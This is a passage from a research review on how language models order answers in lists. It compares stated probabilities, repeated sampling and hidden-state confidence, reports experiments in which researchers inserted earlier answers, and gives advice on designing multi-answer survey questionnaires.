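The most direct check is to have the model assign a probability to each answer in its list. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) provides a prompt for this that later studies adapted. With this prompt, the model gives its k best guesses and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that each is correct. The prompt's template puts the most likely guess on the first line, its probability on the next, and so on down to the "k-th most likely guess".

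This template specifies the order in which the model should list its guesses. If the first guess gets the highest number, the model has followed the prompt, which is little evidence of how it would order a list if it were free to choose the order. A mismatch would be more interesting, because it would mean the model's ordering was inconsistent with its own numbers.

Tian and colleagues did not report how often the first-listed guess also had the highest stated probability. They scored only the guess with the highest probability, wherever it was in the list, so their results don't show how often a later guess was right when the first was wrong. In the 392 case reports, when GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, a later one on its list was right 71% of the time, but those lists did not include probabilities.

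Their results do show that asking for more guesses changes the confidence score attached to the best one. They tested five models on trivia questions, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. Calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. GPT-4's errors were as follows.

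| Source of the confidence figure | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 single answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one greatly reduced the error in its confidence on science questions but slightly increased it on trivia. Much of the gain on science came from GPT-4 being less overconfident in general. When the researchers rescaled all the confidences with a single correction, the error for one guess fell from 0.201 to 0.084, not far above the corrected 0.059 for four guesses. The extra guesses didn't help GPT-4 tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A score for how well confidence separates the two was 0.815 with four guesses and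 0.843 with one.

Stated probabilities are also coarse. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that most were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% of one set of maths problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence did not help identify the wrong answers.

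Coarse numbers also produce ties. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to spread its probability over six emotions for a sentence about feeling sad. It gave sadness 0.8, and joy, love, anger and fear 0.05 each. A list has to put those four in some order, but we can't use the stated probabilities to check whether that order reflects a difference in confidence.

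Xiong and colleagues suspected that a model's ranking might be more accurate than its numbers. Their method, Pair-Rank, collects several lists for the same question and ignores the stated probabilities. It then finds the set of probabilities that best explains which answers came before which, assuming that

P(u before v) = P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

Under the Plackett–Luce assumption applied to pairs, the best-fitting probabilities are 0.8 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney if a model lists Canberra before Sydney in four lists out of five and never names another city.

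With five lists per question, Pair-Rank gave GPT-4 an average calibration error of 0.069 across six datasets, compared with 0.120 for a method that used agreement between replies as confidence. The agreement method had a lower error on the maths problems (0.048 against 0.074), and the two methods were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the order of answers across several lists contains usable information about confidence. But the prompt, like Tian and colleagues', asked the model to rank its answers. Pair-Rank also needs several lists per question, because with only one, the best fit pushes the first answer's probability towards 100% whatever the question.

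Stated probabilities are still not a dependable standard for checking rank. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested eight open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on four sets of maths problems. The average calibration error was 35 percentage points for stated confidence and 42 for the average token probability. If rank disagreed with either measure on such problems, the measure could be wrong.

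### One estimate or five

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared single and multiple estimates in 15 set-ups, some with newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each item describes a scene and asks how likely a statement about it is to be true. Other versions of the item add a sentence that should make the statement more or less likely. The model gives either a single probability or five probabilities, each with a weight for how likely that estimate is. The weights must add up to 1.

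The five entries are competing estimates for one statement, not answers to a question, so they are only an analogy for a survey list. But the prompt has no instruction to put the most likely estimate first, so any link between position and weight would come from the model.

One published reply suggests a link between an estimate's place in the list and its weight. For a scene with an older woman at a computer in an Apple store, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave estimates of 15%, 20%, 12%, 25% and 8%, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. If the model wrote them in that order, no weight is higher than the one before it, while the estimates go up and down. This is a single case, and Jhang does not report how often the first estimate had the highest weight.

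Another test allows a rough comparison between the first entry in a list and a single reply. Jhang asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini for five estimates without weights for each of 150 combinations of scene, statement and added information, and compared them with the single estimates for the same items. If the first entry is what the model would have given when asked for only one estimate, it should be closer to the single estimate than the average of all five is.

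| Model | First estimate minus single estimate | Average of five minus single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −4.8 points | −5.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −6.6 points | −5.1 points |

The first estimate was slightly closer for one model and further away for the other. Because high and low differences can cancel out in these averages, they don't show how often the first estimate matched the single one on individual items. The averages also provide no evidence that the first entry stands in for a single reply.

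The weights were more informative. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the highest-weighted estimate responded more strongly to new information, in the expected direction, than the weighted average did. The weighted average responded more than the plain average. The exception was OLMo-2, a small model whose weights usually didn't add up to 1.

The format with five weighted estimates also produced fewer extreme probabilities (5% or less, or 95% or more) in every set-up. Their share of replies fell from 24% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol. So a model that gives an answer 96% in one format and 88% in the other may not have become less confident.

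### Asking for one answer many times

A model's best guess can mean the answer it gives most often when asked for just one. To test whether lists start with that answer, a researcher can collect lists and single answers to the same question and count how often the first item in a list is the most frequent single answer. None of the studies discussed here reports that count for survey questions. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, by Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, does compare separate replies with lists of candidates written in one go, but on quality, variety and efficiency.

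Any count of how often the first-listed answer matches the model's most common single answer needs a baseline. If the model draws its first-listed answer from the same distribution as its single answers, the two will match as often as the most common answer appears in single replies. The match rate would be 45% for a model that most often names the shower and does so in 45% of single replies, and 98% for a model that gives the same answer 98% of the time. High agreement may therefore simply reflect the model's tendency to repeat an answer.

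In the presentation of *SimpleStrat*, a method for getting more varied replies, a model invited to play rock paper scissors picks rock 99 times out of 100. A list of the three moves would probably start with rock too, and so agree with the single answers, but that order could come from the name of the game.

Gekhman and colleagues showed how much a sampled answer can differ from the favourite. They collected 1,000 single answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The most frequent answer was right for 22.0% of questions, the greedy answer for 21.2%, and an answer picked at random from the thousand for only 13.3%. The greedy and most frequent answers may often have been the same, although their similar accuracy doesn't prove it. The first item in one list sampled at temperature 1 is more like the random pick.

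A model shows mode collapse when it keeps giving the same answer even though many would do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the human preferences used in later training. Annotators choose between replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang and colleagues say that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and call this typicality bias. If two jokes are equally funny, for example, annotators tend to choose the more familiar one.

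Suppose a model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before this training, and the reward for familiarity has the effect of cubing them. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The order and quality of the answers haven't changed, but the first now looks far more certain. Typicality bias is a different explanation from Wagner and Abend's, in which rewards for correct single predictions make a model repeat its most probable answer, but both could operate at once.

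Verbalized Sampling is a prompting method that tries to recover the lost variety. The model writes several responses with a probability for each, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a request for five jokes about coffee produces a list that starts with one joke at 0.35 and another at 0.25. The first joke has the highest probability, but the software would select it only 35% of the time.

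The meaning of these numbers depends on the task. Jhang describes how Zhang and colleagues checked them on questions with a limited set of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. They compared each answer's stated probability with how often the answer occurs in a body of text. This tests whether the number reflects how common an answer is, not how likely it is to be right. For example, the correct probability under this test might be 0.15 for California and 0.005 for Vermont, though a model can be equally confident that both are American states.

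For a survey about what people usually say, how common an answer is in writing may be the more useful quantity. But it helps only if people write about things as often as they would mention them in a survey. GPT-2 missed light bulbs in ProtoQA, which suggests that they don't always.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities add to an ordinary list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a list with probabilities covered 87% of the possible answers and a plain list covered 93%. With Llama 8B, the list with probabilities covered about one percentage point more. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing prompts or sampling settings was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

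A model's stated distribution and its repeated answers can differ considerably. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two on nine tasks in which models had to reproduce the distribution of people's responses. In one version, a model answered many times as an individual, and the researchers added up the replies. In the other, it wrote out the whole distribution at once. The written distributions tended to be closer to the human ones. Models' performance in the two versions was only moderately correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

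Jang and colleagues found that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from, which complicates any test of rank. Suppose a model says that 45% of people would mention breakfast and 40% a shower, but when asked for a single answer, it names the shower 98 times out of 100. Its list can match the percentages by starting with breakfast or match the single answers by starting with the shower, but it can't do both.

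### Answers that a model rates highly but rarely writes

Hidden states provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its hidden states ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on its output probabilities. They found hidden knowledge in all three models they tested, with an average relative gap of 40% between the two kinds of score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

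One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Four of the candidate answers had the following scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
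| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Gemma answers "BMW" about 76% of the time, although it has the lowest internal score of the four answers. When asked whether a proposed answer was true, Gemma rated Volvo Buses above BMW but level with BMW Group. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so counting replies could not have revealed that it scored higher than BMW based on the model's hidden states.

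For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest internal score raised accuracy from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Like Ma and colleagues' linear probe, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so its scores don't show that the model treats Volvo Buses as its best guess. Gekhman and colleagues also collected single answers rather than lists, and the model might well have listed Volvo second if asked for three companies. Still, if the best guess is the answer with the highest internal score, the first-listed answer can be a different one.

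Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a separate question, whether models use their internal confidence to decide when to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. In a separate prompt, each model saw its own answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

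Models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the alternatives tested, such as the type of question or how easily relevant text could be retrieved. The stated rating helped predict abstention even after accounting for the output probability, but it was worse than the output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The hidden states contained more information about confidence than either measure, so a rank that matched both could still miss some of that information.

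To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the hidden states of one of the models, Gemma 3 27B. From the questions it answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction for confidence. On other questions, the model abstained less often when they added a small amount of this direction and more often when they subtracted it. The change worked mainly by shifting probability between abstaining and the real answers, rather than by altering how much confidence the model needed before it answered.

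This makes it plausible that confidence also affects the order of a list, but the experiment did not involve lists. The direction it used concerns whether to answer rather than which answer is better, so strengthening that direction might lead a model to list more answers without changing their order.

### The same order at 90% and at 30%

Even a list in perfect order of confidence doesn't show how confident the model is. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers two questions, each with one right answer, and sorts its answers perfectly.

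| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

Both lists contain three answers, with the most likely first, but the order doesn't show how likely each answer is to be right. The first answer has a 90% chance of being right for question 1 and a 30% chance for question 2. When the first answer is wrong, one of the other two is right 90% of the time for question 1 (9% out of 10%) and 64% of the time for question 2 (45% out of 70%).

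Counting how often first-listed answers are right doesn't remove the problem. If half the questions in a survey are like question 1 and half are like question 2, first-listed answers are right 60% of the time overall, but that average is 30 points too high or too low for every individual question.

Repeated lists can help if the model samples its answers in proportion to its confidence. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the first answer would come before the second in 94% of lists for question 1 (90/96), but in only 55% for question 2 (30/55). Pair-Rank uses these frequencies. If the model always sorts its answers, or its training has made it highly repetitive, the order hardly varies and the frequencies no longer reflect how confident it is.

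Order also gives only the ratios between the answers' probabilities. Probabilities of 90%, 6% and 3% produce the same frequencies of "before" and "after" as 45%, 3% and 1.5%, even though the second set leaves about a 50% chance that none of the three answers is right. Pair-Rank makes the probabilities of the listed answers add up to 100%, so it would overstate the model's confidence in the second case.

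A list of answers to one question doesn't show whether a model is more confident about that question than about another. To make that comparison, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models two questions with their answers and asked which one they were more confident they had answered correctly. They repeated this with many pairs and calculated a score for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. They chose this approach partly because GPT-4 had given the same confidence, 0.9, for half the examples in an earlier study.

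Across five models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, the comparisons picked out correct answers 3.5% better on average than asking directly for a confidence figure. They would place question 1 above question 2, which rank cannot do. But the scores are still relative, and converting them to percentages requires checking how often answers at each level are right.

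## Experiments that change the earlier answers

In the earlier example, a model asked for two fruits writes "apple" and then "mango", although far more people would say "orange". Mango may have been the model's second choice before it wrote "apple", or orange may have been, and writing "apple" made mango more likely. By the chain rule, both explanations can produce the same lists. To tell which is right, a researcher has to see what the model writes second when something else comes first.

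Ordinary lists provide some evidence of how earlier answers affect later ones. If a model samples its answers without reasoning first, chance decides whether a list opens with "apple" or "banana", so comparing the two groups of lists is as good as an experiment. But if 98 of 100 lists open with "apple", only two are left to compare them with. And if the model reasons first, the same hidden reasoning may determine both the earlier and later answers. Researchers can avoid the first problem by writing the earlier answer themselves, and the second by also turning reasoning off.

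### Changing a single yes or no

The most tightly controlled test of this kind uses successive questions rather than a list. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave models two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong prompted the models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then inserted the first answer as if the model had written it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the model's answers to the second question. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so only that token could explain a difference in the second answers.

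The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six questions about each. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, so there were 3,600 pairs in total. Armstrong tested 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models.

If p is the probability of "yes" to the second question, the effect of the first answer is a difference in log-odds:

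shift = ln(p / (1 − p)) after "Yes" − ln(p / (1 − p)) after "No"

If p is 60% after "Yes" and 50% after "No", the shift is 0.41. A positive shift means that the first answer moved the second towards it, and a negative shift means that it moved the second away.

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by an average of 71 points, always towards the first answer. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, most pairs shifted away from the first answer. Some of these shifts may follow from the meaning of the questions, since a model that has just called a tomato a fruit has less reason to call it a vegetable. Meaning can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 the share of pairs that shifted towards the first answer was 12% under the survey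 prompt and 81% under a prompt to be a helpful assistant.

Armstrong then looked for the effect inside the models. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the hidden state after "No" from the one after "Yes", then averaged the differences over questions to get a shared direction. In the layers where information about the earlier answer reaches later text, Armstrong ablated this direction by replacing each hidden state's component along it with the average value in ordinary text. This left at most 15% of the shift in every model. In the instruction-tuned models, ablating a random direction left at least 75%. Most of the influence therefore came from a signal common to all the topics.

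As a side effect, the ablation raised perplexity on ordinary text by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but in Gemma 2 27B perplexity rose to 15 times its normal level, and the model lost 23 points on a general knowledge test. When the ablation skipped the first token of the text, where many models concentrate their attention, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma 2 27B.

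Even then, the ablation changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Qwen3-1.7B kept its answer to only 60% of these questions, and Qwen3-4B to 66%. The shared direction apparently carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, so the second answer after ablation is not always the one the model would have given had it not answered the first question.

Armstrong's results show that a model's own answer can change its next one even when nobody asks it to be consistent. They don't show how strong this effect is in lists. Unlike a yes-or-no question, a list has many possible answers, and an item such as "take a shower" shouldn't appear twice. Armstrong also notes that answers the model generates itself may have a different effect from inserted ones.

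### When one answer has nearly all the probability

An earlier answer can also have an effect that sampling would miss. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 3. If the log-odds started at 1, the probability of "yes" falls from 73% to 12%. If they started at 8, it falls from 99.97% to 99.3%, and a researcher who collects 100 replies may well see no change. High starting probabilities are common. When Armstrong's instruction-tuned models answered the second question on its own, they gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in about two-thirds of pairs.

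Kang (2026) ran into this problem in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, which tests whether a regularity in human surveys also holds for a language model. In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked half the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then whether Al Gore was. It asked the other half about Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. But the share of people who gave the two men different answers was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

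The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", states that these two shares are equal. It comes from a model of human judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, but the equality itself needs only ordinary probabilities. For questions A and B,

q = [P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes)] − [P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)]

The first bracket is the chance that the two answers differ when A comes first, and the second is the same chance when B comes first. The equality holds if q = 0, and q is very close to 0 across 72 sets of human data. The equality can hold even when order changes how many people say yes to each question, as happened with the questions about Clinton and Gore.

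Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose shifts changed sign with the prompt in Armstrong's study. Kang read the probability of each first answer, inserted that answer, and then read the probabilities of the second answers. Multiplying the first answer's probability by the second's gives the probability of each pair of answers. The equality held to within 0.02 for 5 pairs of questions and failed for 13.

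One of the five shows that a pass does not rule out a large effect of question order. When question A came first, the model said yes to both questions with a probability of 39% and no to both with 61%, averaged over two ways of labelling the options. When question B came first, it always said no to both. Reversing the order therefore changed the probability of "yes" by 39 percentage points on each question, but q was 0 because the model's two answers never differed in either order.

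The larger problem was saturation. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements, which was true of 17 of the 18 pairs. When the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still saturated. With saturation, details that should not matter could reverse an answer completely. Swapping the options' A and B labels changed whether the equality held for 4 of 13 pairs, and in one pair moved q from −0.56 to 0.92. Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation before treating a model's next-token probabilities as a distribution of survey answers.

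This study also concerns successive questions, so the equality has no direct counterpart in a free list, where the model answers one question and chooses what comes first. But researchers can insert each possible first answer into a list in the same way, and they would face the same problem with saturation. If a model writes "eat breakfast" second in 99 lists out of 100 whatever comes first, the first answer may still influence the second, but too weakly to displace "eat breakfast".

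### Changing the order or the whole history

In a questionnaire with many items, earlier answers have more chances to affect later ones. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer 36 questions in a single reply for each of 1,141 invented Korean adults. One version always used the same question order, and the other gave each persona its own random order. Five of the eight measures of media and technology use differed significantly between the two versions.

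| Percentage who use | Fixed order | Random order | Actual survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4 | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1 | 49.8 | 22.9 |
| Generative AI | 41.1 | 46.9 | 13.8 |
| Social networks | 49.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| Metaverse services | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Repeating the fixed order changed at most 14% of personas' answers to any of the eight questions, while randomizing the order changed up to 32%. The random order brought three of the five measures closer to the survey and moved two further away. The average error over all eight questions fell from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

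Each of the 36 listed answers responds to a different question. Reordering the questions changes both the earlier questions and the earlier answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the answers. In the fixed order, the question about short-form video came right after questions about streaming and YouTube, and Kim and Cho suggest that this position may partly explain the low figure. The earlier questions could have had that effect even without answers, much as one cue can prime people's response to the next.

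*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. It compared having models judge several criteria in one request with having them judge each in a separate request, and found significant differences on many criteria. Separate requests remove both the earlier answers and the other questions, so either could explain the differences.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns, each time looking up a number in a table and adding it. They kept the questions the same but replaced the earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right. The researchers counted an answer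 as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the models were making new mistakes and not just carrying old ones forward.

In a list, too, one wrong answer could make the next more likely to be wrong, so later answers would be less accurate. But listing three survey answers is very different from doing a hundred turns of arithmetic. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were also unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not hold for lists, because the Qwen3 models reasoned again at each turn, whereas a model that reasons once before writing a whole list doesn't reason between answers.

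### Changes within one list

In some lists, the first item is the least representative. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) showed two models 64 random numbers from a bell curve and had them continue with 64 more. They used seven curves, with means from −50 to 50, and repeated the test 100 times for each. The first numbers the models wrote tended to be too low, as if pulled towards about −30. Later numbers moved towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting it before settling close to it.

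The researchers then gave each model only its own 64 numbers and had it continue again. The table shows the average first number from Llama 3.1 8B in both rounds.

| True mean | After 64 numbers from the curve | After 64 numbers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

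On average, the first number was 5.3 away from the true mean in the first round and 2.4 away in the second. It moved much closer for means of 10 and 0 but further away for 30 and −30. For the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the average distance fell from 2.2 to 1.3, but none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

Yan and colleagues suggest that text a model didn't write is less familiar to it than its own output, so the model relies more on general habits at the start and follows the prompt better as its own text accumulates. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, the model's numbers may be easier to continue because they vary less.

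This experiment concerns answers within one list, and it is a clear counterexample to the idea that the first item is always the best. If survey lists worked this way, later answers would match human answers better than the first. But random numbers can repeat and none of them is a best guess, whereas a survey question may have one clear favourite. Yan and colleagues name free text as the main untested case.

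*The Canonical Order Problem* comes closer to the experiment needed for lists because it changed the first item directly. The researchers began the model's reply with one or more members of a set and let the model complete the list. The F1 scores for Gemma 3 12B, out of 100, were as follows.

| Start of the list | Sets of under 15 | Sets of over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 92.5 | 80.9 |
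| First member in the usual order | 92.2 | 82.6 |
| One random member | 90.1 | 72.8 |
| Several random members | 84.7 | 48.2 |

The model listed Formula 1 champions mostly in chronological order when it had to start with Giuseppe Farina, the first champion. When it had to start with Max Verstappen instead, it followed no clear order and left out more champions.

The first item in a list can therefore change what follows. But a single unusual first item lowered scores only a little on short sets, and survey lists are usually even shorter. These sets also have fixed, known members, and the scores measure how many of them the model found, not whether its second answer was the one most people would give.

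### Fixing the first answer by hand

The decisive experiment would apply the same method to a survey question. A researcher would ask a model for three things people do before work, write the first answer into the model's reply, and let the model continue. After repeating this many times with each of several first answers, the researcher would compare the second answers.

The supplied answers should be ones that the model sometimes lists first anyway, so that the list starts as one of the model's own might. Many answers may qualify, since *Ask Again* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity received the same prompts repeatedly, the first item often changed between runs, even when the list contained the same items.

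A change in the second answer does not by itself show that the first answer influenced it, because using up one answer always leaves more probability for the others. The Plackett–Luce model provides the baseline. In the earlier example, A, B and C had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, both for the language model and for people. If the researcher fixes A as the first answer and it has no further influence, B should come second in 60% of lists (0.3/0.5) and C in 40%. The expected human match at rank 2 is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%.

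Now suppose that the model writes B second in only 20% of these lists and C in 80%. The match at rank 2 is then 22%, which is 28 points lower than the 50% for A at rank 1. If B had come second in 60% of the lists, as predicted, the match would still have fallen by 24 points, because A is no longer available and the remaining answers are less popular. The other 4 points arise because writing A pushed the model from B towards C.

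The researcher should also fix C as the first answer. The baseline predicts that the odds of A against B will stay at 5 to 3, which puts A second in 62.5% of lists. If A comes second in 90%, writing C has made A more likely, and the second answer would match people better than predicted. Earlier answers can therefore raise the match at rank 2 as well as lower it, and a researcher who fixed only the model's usual first answer would miss this.

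## How to design and score a multi-answer questionnaire

A researcher should first decide whether the questionnaire is meant to find the model's favourite answer, find the range of answers it would give, or predict what people would say.

A researcher can find a model's favourite answer by asking for one answer many times in fresh conversations and counting the replies. These counts are a poor estimate of how people's answers are distributed, because many models repeat the same answer too often. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion-survey questions in the role of 100 different people. To match the real survey, 46% of the replies would have had to move to another option, compared with 22% when they asked GPT-4o for the percentages directly. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

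Some studies need a separate reply from each simulated person rather than a single set of percentages. For these studies, Jang and colleagues varied the question's wording and the order of its options between calls, which reduced the gap by about a fifth.

The number of repetitions matters more if the aim is to find the range of answers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had open models spread probability over 300 airports as destinations for a described traveller. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, one reply from the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, included 19 destinations, and 20 replies together included 32. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number rose from 29 to 100. The most probable destinations settled after a few replies, so finding them takes fewer repetitions than finding the rare ones.

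### Five ways to ask

The table compares five formats for one question, assuming 100 repetitions and ten candidate answers.

| Format | What it isolates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per fresh conversation | The model's preference with no earlier answer in view | 100 short requests |
| A list in any order | The order the model uses when nobody specifies one | 100 requests with longer replies |
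| A list from most to least likely | The ranking the model gives on request | 100 requests with longer replies |
| A list in reverse or random order | Whether human match depends on the answer or on its position | 100 requests, plus a check that the model followed the order |
| A separate rating of each candidate, after shuffling | The model's judgement of an answer apart from its place in a list | 1,000 short requests |

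The researcher needs the single-answer distribution from the first format to interpret the results of all the others. The prompt for the second format should say "in any order", because a model may otherwise respond as if asked for a ranking. If the first answers are the same with and without a request to rank, the model probably uses a similar order by default.

A request for a ranked list needs to define "likely". "Start with the answer most people would give" calls for a prediction about people, while "start with the answer you are most sure is correct" calls for a ranking by the model's own confidence.

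Asking the model to list its least likely answer first separates the effect of an answer's position from that of its popularity. Suppose "take a shower" usually comes first and best matches people's answers. If it still matches best when the model lists it last, the match is due to the answer itself, not its position. But reversing the order may change which answers the model chooses, so the researcher should check whether the lists contain the same items.

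Software should generate the random order, since models are bad at producing one. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78% of calls. The software could draw an order such as "second most likely, then third, then first" and put it in the prompt. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) did something similar with a scheduling task. Its prompt listed possible start times so that the first workable one in the list was not the earliest. A model that followed the list would therefore give a different answer from one that always chose the earliest time.

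To rate answers separately, the researcher first collects candidates from the other formats, then asks about each one in a fresh conversation. These ratings may not match the order in which the model lists the answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a question that both helium and oganesson answer correctly. A model that judges answers well should accept both, but it will rarely say oganesson when it has to name an answer itself. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the agreement between naming and judging answers by correlating the log-odds of writing each candidate with the log-odds of saying "yes" to it.

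Ratings also need a cut-off, which the researcher should set in advance. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested models on select-all-that-apply questions with known answers. When they asked a small DeepSeek model a yes-or-no question about each option, it accepted 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of all the options it accepted were correct. This format also took 15,517 runs of the model, compared with 1,650 for reading the options' probabilities once per question.

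Xu and colleagues propose a method for fixed options called Choice Funnel. The model picks one option, the software removes it, and the model picks again from the rest. After the first pick, the software adds "none of the above" to the options, and the process stops when the model chooses it or when the top option's probability crosses a threshold. Across seven small models, Choice Funnel needed 64% fewer runs than asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and it got more questions completely right. It also suits research on rank because the prompt for the second choice doesn't contain the first answer, so the first choice can affect the second only by no longer being available, as in the Plackett–Luce baseline.

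By contrast, Troshin and colleagues describe an iterative method in which the researcher asks for one answer at a time and shows the model its list so far. This requires one request per answer, and earlier answers still influence later ones.

Another option is to compare candidates in pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares every pair, using a random presentation order, four versions of the prompt and random identifiers instead of fixed labels. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so repeating each comparison just ten times would take 450 requests.

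### The order of options in the prompt

When the prompt shows options, their order can affect both which ones the model chooses and which it writes first. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this with 43 models and 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They labelled the options A, B, C and so on and read the probability of each letter. They then moved the answers through all possible orders, keeping the letters in alphabetical order, and averaged the results:

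P(answer) = (1/N) × Σ P(answer | order)

The sum runs over all N orders. Each answer is labeled A equally often, so a model that responds only to the content should choose A with an average probability of 1/k when there are k options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the difference between the actual average and 1/k the model's A-bias. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 80% on a yes-or-no question whatever A stands for, "yes" gets 80% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average for "yes" is 50%, and the A-bias is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points.

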